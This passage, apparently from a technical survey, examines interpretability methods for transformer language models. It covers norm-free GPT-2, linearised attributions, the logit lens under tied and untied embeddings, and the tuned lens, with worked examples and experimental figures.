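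|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

An increase of 0.025 means that the model's probability for the correct token is about 2.5% lower, on a geometric average. The gap to the control models is small, but longer fine-tuning did not close it.

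The filter removes texts with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as certain control characters. Without it, the average loss of the norm-free GPT-2 XL on the Pile was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. Three texts out of 10,000 caused nearly all of the increase, with losses of up to 5 million on single tokens, and the median loss was almost normal. A final norm limits the length of the vector that enters the unembedding, and therefore the size of the logits. Without one, an unfamiliar input can push the logits to any value.

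Removing the norm eliminated the error in attribution. Baroni and colleagues compared the frozen share of every attention head in GPT-2 small with its direct effect on the correct token's logit, using 1,000 texts of 512 tokens. The average error was 49% of the average size of the direct effect in the original model, 58% in the fine-tuned control and 0% in the norm-free model. The 0% follows from the algebra, so the 49% is the informative result. The error was not consistently proportional to the direct effect, which fits the formula above, where the error depends on the rest of the logit.

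Removing LayerNorm didn't measurably improve attribution patching. Nanda had called LayerNorm "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" for this method, and Baroni and colleagues expected more accurate estimates without it. They tested GPT-2 small on 480 prompts that require the model to choose the right name to complete a sentence, and patched the residual stream before each layer. The average improvement was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. They suggest that other nonlinearities limit the method, and the attention softmax and the MLPs are the obvious candidates. They tested only one task and patched the whole stream at a position, so freezing the norm might still help when estimating the effects of single heads.

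Removing the norms also disabled a mechanism that the original models use. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* examined neurons that write large vectors in directions the unembedding almost ignores. These neurons contribute almost nothing directly to any logit, but they lengthen the residual vector, so the final norm shrinks all the other contributions. For example, if the residual vector is (3, 4, 0) and the unembedding ignores the third coordinate, a neuron that writes (0, 0, 12) increases the vector's length from 5 to 13. Every logit shrinks to 38% of its previous value. The tokens keep the same ranking, but their probabilities become more even.

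Direct logit attribution gives such a neuron a share of zero. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) revealed the mechanism by ablating each neuron twice, once normally and once with the final norm's scale held constant. For some neurons, holding the scale constant left only a small fraction of the total effect.

In the norm-free GPT-2 models, the same neurons still have large weights, but ablating them has almost no effect. In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating the top three lowered the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, by more than 3%, while the loss changed by only about 0.1%. The norm-free models are also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 and calibration worsened. The disabled neurons explain only part of this. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the corresponding neurons in the fine-tuned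 control of GPT-2 small, its entropy matched that of the norm-free model, but their losses still differed by about 0.06.

A norm-free GPT-2 is thus a slightly different model, in which at least one mechanism no longer works. Baroni and colleagues consider its internals similar enough to the original's for it to serve as a stand-in, but they advise caution. An exact attribution in the norm-free model is only indirect evidence about the original model.

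### Norm removal beyond GPT-2

Nobody appears to have published the same result for a large RMSNorm model such as Llama 3 8B. It is mathematically possible, since only the division has to be removed, but the training is difficult. Even with GPT-2, gradients sometimes exploded during the removal, most often at the norms on the value path, and the larger sizes needed resource-intensive tuning of the training settings.

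The available RMSNorm evidence comes from much smaller models. In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) trained models of 1 to 30 million parameters on simple children's stories. They started with ordinary RMSNorm and gradually blended each norm into a fixed linear map, using the same blending weight for all of them. Removing the norms inside the layers raised the validation loss by about 0.7–1.5%. Removing the final norm as well raised it by 0.8–1.8% over the baseline, excluding one failed run.

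Kanavalau and colleagues' preferred version keeps the final norm, which is the norm that makes direct logit attribution inexact. They explain that it is hard to remove because it stops the length of the last residual vector from affecting the loss. Without it, once the correct token has the highest logit, lengthening that vector lowers the loss further, so training keeps inflating the logits. They could replace the norm with a penalty that holds the vector's length near a target, but training was more fragile.

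*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) shows that the approach can also work with a different form of attention. It removed all 25 norms from a GPT-2-sized model built for formal verification, which uses sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can set attention weights to exactly zero. The norm-free model's loss was only 0.0087 higher than that of the model it started from, but it had also received 5,000 more training steps. The original model used LayerNorm, so the result doesn't show whether the approach works for large RMSNorm models.

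### Treating the norm as a constant for one input

Another option leaves the model as it is and extends the freezing step to all its nonlinear parts. For one particular input x\*, an RMSNorm without a gain does the same as multiplication by the constant 1/s(x\*). Other parts of a modern transformer can be written in the same way, as a matrix that depends on the input multiplied by the input itself:

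| Part | What is frozen | What stays linear |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | the scale factor | the residual vector |
| Attention | all attention weights | the values |
| Gated activation in the MLP | the gate, such as sigmoid(x) in x · sigmoid(x) | the term the gate multiplies |

Golden, in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, used this in 2025 to turn the whole computation for a given text into one matrix per input token. The software "detaches" the frozen quantities, which means that it uses their normal values in the forward pass but treats them as constants when it computes derivatives. The resulting derivative matrices J_i reproduce the last vector before the unembedding:

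`y = Σ_i J_i x_i`

Here x_i is the input embedding of token i. In double precision, the relative error was below 10⁻¹³ for Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Ordinary derivatives, which include the nonlinear terms, did not reproduce the output.

The method requires linear layers without biases, so it suits many current models better than it suits GPT-2. Sandwich norms only add more frozen scale factors. RoPE and QK-norm cause no difficulty because they affect only the attention weights, which the method freezes. Computing all the matrices for an eight-token text took about 20 seconds for Qwen 3 14B on a GPU with 40 GB of memory. For longer texts, Golden computed only the leading directions of each matrix, and the longest text tested had just over 400 tokens.

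These matrices have a simple structure. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". Golden decomposed each token's matrix into its main input and output directions, and a few directions accounted for most of each matrix. The strongest output directions corresponded to words such as "most" and "first", and input directions corresponded to "bridge", "Marin" and "is".

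The tiny reconstruction error is weak evidence that the map explains the prediction. The algebra guarantees a close match at the original input, so the error mainly confirms that the code froze the right terms. For example, freezing one factor of x² at x = 3 gives the map 3x, which correctly returns 9 at x = 3 but returns 12 at x = 4, where the true value is 16. Golden likewise notes that the map is accurate only at the exact input, and that the correct matrices are very different a short distance away.

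The map describes how information from the input reached the output, given the attention weights, gates and scale factors of that run, but not how the model computed those quantities. For example, an induction head reads "Harry Potter … Harry", attends to "Potter" and copies it. With the attention frozen, the vector at "Potter" gets the credit for this step. The two occurrences of "Harry" get none for directing the head there, although matching them is the most important part of the mechanism. The attribution also misses confidence neurons, because their effect runs through the frozen scale factor.

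Golden also ran a causal test. He computed matrices for "The Golden Gate", where the model predicts "Bridge", and mixed their output into a middle layer while the model continued other texts. Qwen 3 8B then completed "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the matrices contain a usable direction for the concept. It is weaker evidence that they capture the model's computation, because a matrix with one dominant output direction produces much the same vector for most inputs.

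Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, replace a model's MLPs with a large set of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time, and connect the features with weighted arrows. Each arrow represents a linear effect. To make these effects linear, the method fixes the attention weights and the norms' scale factors at their values for the prompt. A graph can therefore show which features contributed to an answer through the observed attention pattern, but not how the model computed that pattern.

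For the norms, simple arithmetic can supply some of the missing explanation. In an RMSNorm model, ignoring ε, the squared scale factor is itself a sum over components:

`s² = x · x / d = Σ_i (c_i · x) / d`

One can therefore calculate how much each component contributed to s². In the confidence neuron example, the vector (0, 0, 12) contributes 144 of 169 parts, or 85%, though its share of every logit is zero. Listing these contributions next to the frozen shares would show which components act mainly through the norm. Attention weights have no equally simple decomposition because they come from products of queries and keys passed through a softmax.

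### A cap on the logits

The bounded function that Gemma 2 applies to its logits, known as logit soft-capping, is a second nonlinearity between the contributions and the prediction. A footnote in *Centered Ablation* (2026) gives the formula for a logit z:

`capped logit = 30 · tanh(z / 30)`

The result always lies between −30 and 30. The function increases everywhere, so the highest-scoring token stays the same, but it compresses large logits more than small ones. After capping, logits of 4 and 2 are 1.98 apart, while logits of 30 and 28 are 0.88 apart.

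Frozen shares add up to the uncapped logit z, not to the capped one. A head that contributes 2 to the difference between two tokens' uncapped logits can therefore have very different effects on their probabilities, depending on how large those logits are. Multiplying all of a token's shares by the ratio of its capped to its uncapped logit would make them add up to the capped logit. But the ratio differs between tokens, so a head that raised two logits equally would then appear to raise one more than the other.

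It is cleaner to attribute the uncapped logits and label them as uncapped. Measuring a component's effect on the prediction then requires removing the component, recomputing the final norm and reapplying the cap. If software returns only capped logits, the uncapped ones can be recovered with the cap's exact inverse, z = 30 · artanh(capped logit / 30), although rounding errors grow as the capped value approaches 30.

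## The logit lens when input and output embeddings differ

The logit lens works only if earlier layers represent tokens in the same basis as the last layer. GPT-2 guarantees this at the start of the network by using the same matrix for its input and output embeddings. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) note in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* that this tying is uncommon above 70 billion parameters, so most of the largest models lack the guarantee.

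### What the shared matrix did for GPT-2

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist described GPT-2's shared embedding matrix as a dictionary between tokens and vectors. GPT-2 uses the matrix to convert tokens to vectors at the start and vectors to tokens at the end, so it was natural to try it on the vectors in between.

If we ignore position embeddings and normalization, the residual vector for a token s starts as w_s, its row in the matrix shared by the input and output embeddings. The lens then gives every token t the logit w_t · w_s. The input token's own logit is the squared length of its embedding, which is usually the largest logit. For this reason, nostalgebraist expected early layers to look like the input, late layers to look like the output, and the layers between to change gradually from one to the other.

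In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, by contrast, the distribution already looked more like the final prediction than like the input after one layer. But the input token still often ranked in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,257. In a text that used the word "plasma" twice, the first "plasma" stayed unusually well preserved through the layers, which a list of top tokens would not show.

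In other tied models, the logit lens returns the input token through many more layers. Lys and colleagues decoded 1,000 Wikipedia sequences at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and checked whether the input token or the next token was among the top five. The switch from input token to next token came around layer 17 of 26. In one passage, the vector at "chord" decoded to "chord" through layer 9, to "itself" in layers 11 to 17, and to the correct next word, "into", from layer 18. The shared matrix made the first layers readable, but not the middle ones. At a nearby "of", for example, some middle layers decoded to names from program code, such as "BoxDecoration".

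*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports the same tendency in BLOOM and OPT 125M, two other tied models. The top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. This is probably because the vector still contains the input embedding, which the matrix maps back to the input token. That explanation is simpler than reading the lens as a record of the model's changing prediction, which would imply that the model expects each word to repeat.

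### Why untying makes early readings meaningless

In an untied model, the input embedding e_s and the output row w_s are separate vectors. Early layers have to write vectors that later layers can use, but nothing requires those vectors to match the rows of W_U.

The two matrices still affect each other through training. Unless a layer cancels e_s, the stream carries it to the end of the network, where it adds w_t · e_s to the logit of each token t, ignoring the final norm. Training therefore adjusts early vectors so that the complete sum gives good logits, but it doesn't require an early vector to give good logits by itself.

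A model with two coordinates and three tokens shows the difference. Suppose the input is "cat", the correct next token is "sat", and the first layer has changed the vector from (1, 0) to (1, 0.2).

| Token | Input embedding | Output row if untied | Logit with tied matrix | Logit with untied matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | 1 | −0.2 |
| sat | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0.2 | −1 |
| on | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | −1 | 1 |

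The tied lens returns "cat", while the untied lens returns "on", which is neither the input nor the correct continuation. The vector is the same in both cases, and comparing it with the input embeddings identifies "cat". Later layers of the untied model can also use this vector. If they add (−2, 0), it becomes (−1, 0.2) and the top token is "sat".

A meaningless top token is therefore no evidence that information is missing. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) makes the same point by comparing the lens with a probe, a classifier trained on the vectors. If the lens is highly accurate, a probe would also succeed, but a probe can succeed even when the lens fails.

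Counting which kinds of tokens the lens ranks highest can also mislead. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the top tokens in early layers mostly fell outside the 1,000 most frequent ones, and attributes this to the lens's failure to decode those layers. About 98% of a 50,000-token vocabulary lies outside the 1,000 most frequent tokens, so random choices would give much the same result, and the pattern alone doesn't show a preference for rare words.

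Tying does not make the early layers more predictive. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) compares two training runs of OLMo-1B, one with tied embeddings and one with untied embeddings. After linear alignment, the tied matrix was closer to the untied output matrix (average cosine similarity 0.719) than to the untied input matrix (0.525). Early in training, the gradients from the output layer are much larger than those from the input, so they largely determine the shared matrix. The early layers therefore receive embeddings optimized for prediction. Even with a trained correction for each layer, the lens matched the final output less well when the embeddings were tied.

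Models in the same family can differ in whether they tie their embeddings. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2 among the tied models, whereas Llama 3 8B has two matrices. If the logit lens returns input tokens at early layers of the smaller model and noise at early layers of the larger one, the cause may be the output matrix, not the model's size. Lys and colleagues found broadly similar transitions in Llama 3.2 3B, which is tied, and Mistral 7B, which isn't, but they measured similarity to token embeddings instead of decoding. For Mistral, that measurement depends on which of the two matrices supplies the embeddings, which they don't specify.

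### The gain separates the matrices in a tied model

Folding the final norm's gain into the unembedding leaves the input embedding unchanged, so a token's embedding may no longer decode to that token, even in a model that ties its input and output embeddings.

For example, tokens A and B might have embeddings (1, 3) and (3, 1). The raw matrix applied to A's embedding gives A a logit of 10 and B a logit of 6. A gain of (2, 0.5) changes the output rows to (2, 1.5) for A and (6, 0.5) for B. The logits are then 6.5 for A and 7.5 for B, so the lens returns B. Dividing by the scale factor would shrink both logits by the same proportion, leaving their order unchanged.

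The original plots avoided this effect because nostalgebraist normalized the vectors but left out the learned gain, so the unembedding was still the transpose of the input embedding. Later code that applies the complete final norm computes a slightly different lens, even on GPT-2.

### Reading tokens off the weights

The distinction between the two matrices also matters when researchers analyze weights without running the model. The simplest case is the direct path, the route from the input embedding straight to the output:

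`direct path = W_U D_g W_E`

Entry (t, s) of this table shows how the embedding of token s affects the logit of token t, up to a scale factor that depends on s. In a tied model, the table is symmetric because swapping s and t leaves the sum Σ_i g_i w_ti w_si unchanged. "Obama" after "Barack" gets the same entry as "Barack" after "Obama", although only the first order is common in text. If the gains are positive, the diagonal is too, so the direct path raises the input token's own logit. Attention and MLP layers have to correct both problems. In an untied model, the direct path can favour "Obama" after "Barack" without also favouring "Barack" after "Obama".

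The standard token-to-token table for an attention head is W_U W_OV W_E, where W_E is the input embedding, which the head reads from, and W_U is the output matrix. Code written for GPT-2 may use the input embedding in both places, transposed as needed. On Llama 3, this code runs without an error because the input and output matrices have compatible shapes, but it produces the wrong table.

The error can change what a head appears to do. In the three-token example, a head whose OV matrix is the identity copies tokens in the tied model. In the untied model, the same head receives (1, 0) for "cat" and raises the logit of "on". To copy "cat" and "sat" there, the head must map (a, b) to (−b, −a). The matrix for that map doesn't resemble the identity and has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so we can recognize it as copying only after multiplying it by the correct matrix on each side.

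MLP neurons raise the same issue. Each neuron has input weights, which determine what activates it, and an output vector, which it adds to the stream. Multiplying the output vector by W_U shows which tokens the neuron promotes directly. The input weights of an early neuron should be compared with W_E, because the stream there still consists largely of input embeddings. In a tied model, one matrix serves both purposes apart from the gains, so the distinction is easy to overlook.

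Both comparisons are unreliable in the middle of the network. Neurons there read from earlier layers and write to later ones, so their weights need not match either matrix. Such a neuron may still have a clear function even if the tokens listed for it are unrelated.

### Whether to apply the final norm

Researchers also disagree on whether to normalize the vector before unembedding. *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025), a toolkit that adapts the lens to Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, includes the final norm in its formula.

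Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, multiply the vector by W_U directly. The formula in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, does the same. The survey warns that the lens assumes vectors in the format the output layer expects, and in a model with a final norm, those vectors are normalized. Some published formulas may be shorthand for code that applies the norm, so a reader has to check the code.

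The choice can change both the probabilities and the top token. The table applies three versions to the vector (1, 3), with the tokens A and B and the gain from above:

| Version | Logit of A | Logit of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norm | 10 | 6 | 98% |
| Scale factor only | 4.47 | 2.68 | 86% |
| Scale factor and gain | 2.91 | 3.35 | 39% |

In an RMSNorm model, the scale factor divides all logits by the same number, so it changes how concentrated the token probabilities are but not the order of the tokens. The gain can change the order. In a LayerNorm model, subtracting the mean and adding the bias can also change it.

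Without the norm, a longer vector can make the prediction look more confident. Doubling the vector to (2, 6) raises the probability of A from 98% to 99.97%, although the model would output the same probabilities for either vector. Residual vectors tend to grow as layers add to them, so an unnormalized lens can show rising certainty even when their direction doesn't change.

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues calculated the generated token's rank and cross-entropy at each layer, the entropy of the distribution, and whether the token fell within the most probable group. Omitting the scale factor leaves the rank unchanged but alters the other three. They also measured an MLP's contribution of stored knowledge by how much the lens distribution changed from before the MLP to after it. Under the printed formula, an MLP that only lengthened the vector would appear to contribute knowledge.

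Their main result doesn't depend on the lens being accurate. A classifier trained on these measurements predicted whether Llama 3 8B had answered a trivia question correctly with 78% accuracy, compared with 70% for always guessing the more common outcome. The classifier can use any pattern in the measurements, including the length of the vectors. The result shows that the measurements help predict correctness, but not that the decoded tokens are the model's intermediate guesses.

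Applying the norm removes the effect of vector length, so a short early vector and a long late vector with the same direction give identical readings, even though later layers can overwrite the short one far more easily. A 90% probability at an early layer therefore doesn't mean that the prediction is nearly settled. Spike tokens distort the reading further because a few extreme coordinates dominate the norm's scale factor.

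Wang's toolkit records the attention and MLP outputs as well as the stream after each. Each output should be divided by the scale factor of the full stream, which keeps its contribution in proportion. If the norm computes the scale factor from an MLP output of (0.1, 0.3) alone, the reading is the same as for (1, 3), and a minor contribution looks decisive.

A simple test of logit lens code is whether the lens at the last layer reproduces the model's actual output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why models use words they were told to avoid, applied the final norm once and ran this check on every prompt. Code that skips the norm would fail, and so would code that applies it twice, which is an easy mistake because Hugging Face's library typically returns the last hidden state already normalized. With a gain of (2, 0.5), normalizing (1, 1) once gives (2, 0.5) and normalizing again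 gives (2.74, 0.17), so the ratio between the coordinates grows from 4 to 16. Passing the test confirms that the output calculation is correct, but it can't show that earlier layers use the same basis.

### Output layers with extra steps

A few models modify the logits or the unembedding itself, and the lens has to include those steps. Cohere's models, for example, multiply the logits by a constant, which is 1/16 by default. If the raw logits of two tokens differ by 32, the scaled logits differ by 2, and the model gives the higher-scoring token 88% of their combined probability. A lens without the constant would rank the tokens the same way but give the higher-scoring one almost all of that probability.

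Baichuan 2, a Chinese open-weight model, divides each row of its unembedding by the row's length, which can change how tokens rank. Suppose two tokens have rows (4, 0) and (0, 1), and the vector is (1, 2). The stored weights give logits of 4 and 2, so the first token ranks higher. After the division, the logits are 1 and 2, so the second token ranks higher.

When folding the final norm's gain into such a matrix, analysts have to normalize the rows before multiplying by the gain. In the reverse order, every row still points in the right direction, but all rows wrongly end up the same length.

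### How the plain lens performs on other models

The logit lens can fail even when a model's input and output embeddings are tied. GPT-Neo, an early open alternative to GPT-3, has tied embeddings, but the plain lens gives almost nothing useful on its smallest version. Before the last layer, the top tokens are extremely improbable. The larger versions are somewhat more readable, though the tuned-lens study found a systematic bias towards certain tokens in the 2.7-billion-parameter version until the end of the network.

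The token embeddings of the smallest version have an average length of 11.4, and their mean is a vector of length 11. They therefore all point in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.93. After subtracting the mean, the average similarity is close to zero. These figures come from an informal check, but they agree with each other, since (11 / 11.4)² is 0.93.

To see how the offset affects the lens, write each embedding as the mean m plus a token-specific part d_t. Ignoring the norm, the logit of token t for the embedding of s is:

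`(m + d_t) · (m + d_s) = d_t · m + d_t · d_s + terms that are the same for every t`

The softmax cancels the terms that all tokens share, which leaves d_t · m and d_t · d_s. Only d_t · d_s depends on the input. The specific parts have a length of about 3, so d_t · d_s is about 9 when t is the input token. But d_t · m can reach 33 for a token whose specific part points along m, so the lens returns that token for every input.

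Centering the unembedding, as TransformerLens's older loader does by default, doesn't help, because the copy of m it removes from the output rows only adds the same amount to every logit. The copy in the residual vector causes the problem, and subtracting it makes the starting embeddings readable again.

The offset could also explain the failures in GPT-Neo's middle layers if it remains in the stream until the last layer removes it. The persistent bias in the larger version and the lens's success once it includes the final layer both fit this explanation, but neither proves it. Subtracting a fixed offset may also be wrong in layers that have already changed it.

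The broadest test of the lens is indirect. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) examined DoLa, a method that tries to make answers more factual by favouring tokens whose probability grows between an earlier layer's lens reading and the final prediction. DoLa can work only if the earlier reading contains a useful signal. The paper tested it on ten models from seven families, searching for the best settings for each. For five of the ten models, the table shows the share of probability on true answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and accuracy on FACTOR, a test of factual text completion.

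| Model | TruthfulQA, plain | TruthfulQA, DoLa | FACTOR, plain | FACTOR, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.41 | 0.52 | 58% | 63% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.37 | 0.52 | 51% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 76% | 76% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 67% | 67% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.63 | 0.46 | 82% | 82% |

The DoLa paper tested only the first Llama family. Da Silva and colleagues found little or no improvement from DoLa in most of the other families they tested. Their layer-by-layer readings suggest this is because the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both stay low through most of the network and then rise at the same layer, so an early reading can't help to separate them.

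Untied embeddings can't explain why the models differ, because all ten have separate input and output matrices, including Llama 7B, where the method worked. Da Silva and colleagues also compared vocabulary size, number of key-value heads, activation functions and other architectural features, and found no pattern. In OLMo, the late rise appeared by 100 billion training tokens, so the final stage of pretraining didn't cause it.

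Part of the late rise may come from the lens itself. The formula in *Steering off Course* omits the final norm. If the code follows the formula, the short vectors in early layers produce nearly even probabilities, and every prediction sharpens in late layers because the residual stream has grown. Repeating the measurement with the norm would show how much of the rise remains.

Gemma 2 9B, which Da Silva and colleagues plotted separately, was an exception because its top token had a probability of nearly 1 in the early layers. They point out that Google trained the model by distillation, meaning that it learned to imitate a larger model's predictions. Tied embeddings seem a more likely cause. The logit lens also returns the input token in the first layers of the smaller Gemma 2, and it does the same for BLOOM and OPT, which were trained without distillation. Gemma also multiplies its input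 embeddings by the square root of the stream's width, about 60 in the 9B model, which would give the top token an extremely high probability in an unnormalized reading. Checking whether the near-certain token is the input token would largely settle which explanation is right.

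## Lenses that are trained or computed for each layer

The logit lens fails when a middle layer stores information in a different form from the one the unembedding decodes. Two newer methods convert the layer's vector before applying the unembedding. The tuned lens learns a conversion for each layer from the model's own predictions, and the J-lens calculates one from the model's derivatives.

### How the tuned lens works

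In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues start from the fact that the final vector is the current one plus whatever the later layers add:

`x_final = x_l + (outputs of the layers after l)`

The logit lens replaces the part in brackets with zero. If the later layers write much the same vector at every token, a learned constant b_l is a better replacement. A learned matrix A_l then converts the vector from the basis of layer l to that of the last layer:

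`tuned lens(l) = W_U · norm(A_l x_l + b_l)`

A matrix followed by a constant is an affine map. The training works as follows:

1. Set A_l to the identity and b_l to zero, which gives the logit lens.
2. Run the unchanged model on ordinary text and save x_l and the model's final distribution p at every position.
3. Apply the lens to x_l to get its distribution q.
4. Adjust A_l and b_l, and nothing else, to bring q closer to p. Then repeat with more text.

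The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree:

`KL(p, q) = Σ_t p(t) · log(p(t) / q(t))`

The target is the model's own prediction, right or wrong, and not the token that actually comes next in the text.

Belrose and colleagues trained the maps for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens, or about 66 million tokens in total. This took under an hour for all layers of a model on a machine with eight GPUs. Reusing W_U keeps the maps small. For a stream with 4,096 coordinates and a vocabulary of 128,000, A_l has about 17 million entries, whereas a separate output matrix for each layer would have about 524 million. Separate output matrices also took longer to train and often gave worse predictions.

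### What the map can absorb

An affine map can undo a change of basis exactly. In nostalgebraist's thought experiment, a model rotates its vectors by a matrix R at layer l. Setting A_l to the inverse of R restores the original reading.

The map can also remove a constant offset, such as the one in the smallest GPT-Neo's token embeddings, because b_l can subtract the same vector at every token.

A_l can shrink or delete the columns that match coordinates with extreme values. In Pythia 12B, two such coordinates appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics of the later layers. Deleting a coordinate works for every token, but it loses whatever the coordinate encodes.

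The map can't account for the scale factors of the layers it replaces. The final norm isn't a problem, because the lens recomputes its scale factor for every token. But each replaced layer also normalizes its input, so how much the layer adds relative to the stream depends on the length of the stream's vector at that token.

Suppose the only remaining layer normalizes the stream, doubles the first coordinate and adds the result to the second coordinate:

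| Vector at layer l | Scale factor s | What the layer adds | Final vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 2) | (1, 3) |
| (10, 10) | 10 | (0, 2) | (10, 12) |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | (0, −2) | (−1, −3) |

Adding the constant (0, 2) gives the right answer for the first two vectors but turns the third into (−1, 1). No affine map fits all three, because the layer divides by a number that changes from token to token. Training can only find the affine map that best fits typical vectors.

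The map also uses the vector from only one position. If a later attention head will copy a name from earlier in the text, the map can't supply that name unless the current vector already contains some trace of it.

Belrose and colleagues designed the method for pre-norm models. They left OPT 350M out of their plots because it normalizes the residual stream after each layer, so its final vector isn't a plain sum of layer outputs. OLMo 2 normalizes only what each layer adds to the stream, so its final vector is still a sum of those additions and the method should work there too.

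### The 2023 experiments

Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models of up to 20 billion parameters, using 16.4 million tokens of text for each. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a prediction gives more probability to the correct next token. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every model family tested, including GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM and Pythia. GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT 125M have tied embeddings and Pythia has untied ones, so the benefit isn't limited to either kind.

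They also measured bias, meaning the divergence between the model's average prediction over many texts and the lens's. For the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A bias of 4 bits means that the lens underestimates the average probabilities of the tokens the model predicts by a factor of 16, on a geometric average. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M differ from those of Pythia 12B by only 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens had a much lower bias. On a sample passage, it gave plausible predictions throughout the network, while the logit lens gave none before layer 21.

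An earlier fix for GPT-Neo was to run the model's last layer on the intermediate vector before decoding it. Belrose and colleagues tested BLOOM 560M with and without this step, and the tuned lens had the lower perplexity in both cases, so the trained map corrects something that running the last layer does not.

A map trained for one layer usually also works on nearby layers, with a modest loss of accuracy. It also still works after the model is fine-tuned. Belrose and colleagues applied maps trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On general text, these maps diverged from Vicuna's output by at most 0.3 bits per byte more than maps trained on Vicuna itself. On chat data, the difference was not significant.

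The tuned lens had little advantage over a method without a lens in detecting prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to hijack the model. Belrose and colleagues used the sequence of tuned-lens readings to detect them in Pythia 12B. On five of nine tasks, detection was perfect or nearly so, and usually better than with the logit lens. But a standard outlier test on the vectors of one middle layer did equally well on those five, and the tuned lens clearly beat it on only one of the nine.

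### Whether the lens and the model use the same directions

A map could predict the model's output from features that the model itself ignores. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the direction in the stream that, when erased, most changed the lens's output distribution. They erased a direction by replacing its value with the average over many texts. They then repeated the search among directions at right angles to those already found. Finally, they erased the same directions in the model and measured the change in its real output.

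At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two sets of effects had a rank correlation of 0.89. The researchers saw no direction that strongly affected the lens but not the model. Some directions that the lens barely used did affect the model, as expected, since later layers can use information irrelevant to the next token.

The researchers also tested whether the lens's prediction and the model's output change in the same way. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the values along the ten most influential directions with values from another text. The two changes were more similar at later layers, and somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

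### A use on recent models

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) trained tuned lenses for three models that process both images and text, including Qwen3-VL-8B. They showed each model an image and asked it to say in one word whether the image contained a certain object. They then tested whether simple classifiers could recover details of the image from different parts of the model's computation.

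The table gives their accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B on the object's colour and shape in artificial scenes. The lens scores are taken at every layer for the two highest-scoring answer tokens, which in practice are "Yes" and "No".

| What the classifier receives | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 12% | 33% |
| Final logits of the two answer tokens | 14% | 37% |
| Lens scores of the two answer tokens at every layer | 62% | 93% |
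| An equal number of top final logits | 85% | 98% |
| The best single residual vector | 85% | 100% |

The scores for "Yes" and "No" across the layers therefore contain much more information about the image than the final answer does. But an equally long list of ordinary output logits revealed even more about the object, and a user can often get such a list without access to the model's internals. For background objects, the lens scores usually revealed somewhat more than the list of logits. The experiment measures what a classifier can extract, so it can't show whether the lens's top token at a given layer reflects a prediction the model has already made.

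### Does the trained map add a prediction of its own?

The main objection to the tuned lens is that it may output an answer that the model hasn't yet computed at that layer. For example, with the prompt "The capital of France is", the vector at some layer might contain one part for "France" and another for "the answer is a capital city", which a later layer combines to look up "Paris".

A linear map can produce "Paris" without looking up France's capital. Suppose it turns the "France" part into 3 points for "France" and 2 for "Paris", and the "capital city" part into 2 points for every capital. "Paris" then has 4 points, "France" 3 and "Rome" 2, so the lens returns "Paris" even though no layer has retrieved it yet. Training favors this shortcut because the model finally predicts "Paris".

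Belrose and colleagues address a related worry. They point out that the lens is trained to match the model's final distribution, not the correct answers, so training doesn't reward it for learning anything the model doesn't know. But the final distribution also reflects what the later layers compute, so the lens could still learn information that only those layers add.

The causal test also doesn't show whether the lookup has happened. Erasing the "France" part would change both the lens reading and the model's answer, so the two would agree either way. The correlation of 0.89 shows that the lens relies on information the model needs, but not that the model has already turned this information into an answer.

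Belrose and colleagues' own control experiment supports the objection. They applied both lenses to vectors taken from the weights of Pythia 125M and scored how similar in meaning the top tokens were. For one set of directions from the OV matrices, the score rose from 0.116 with the logit lens to 0.167 with the tuned lens. For randomly shuffled matrices, it rose from 0.070 to 0.116, matching the real matrices' score with the logit lens.

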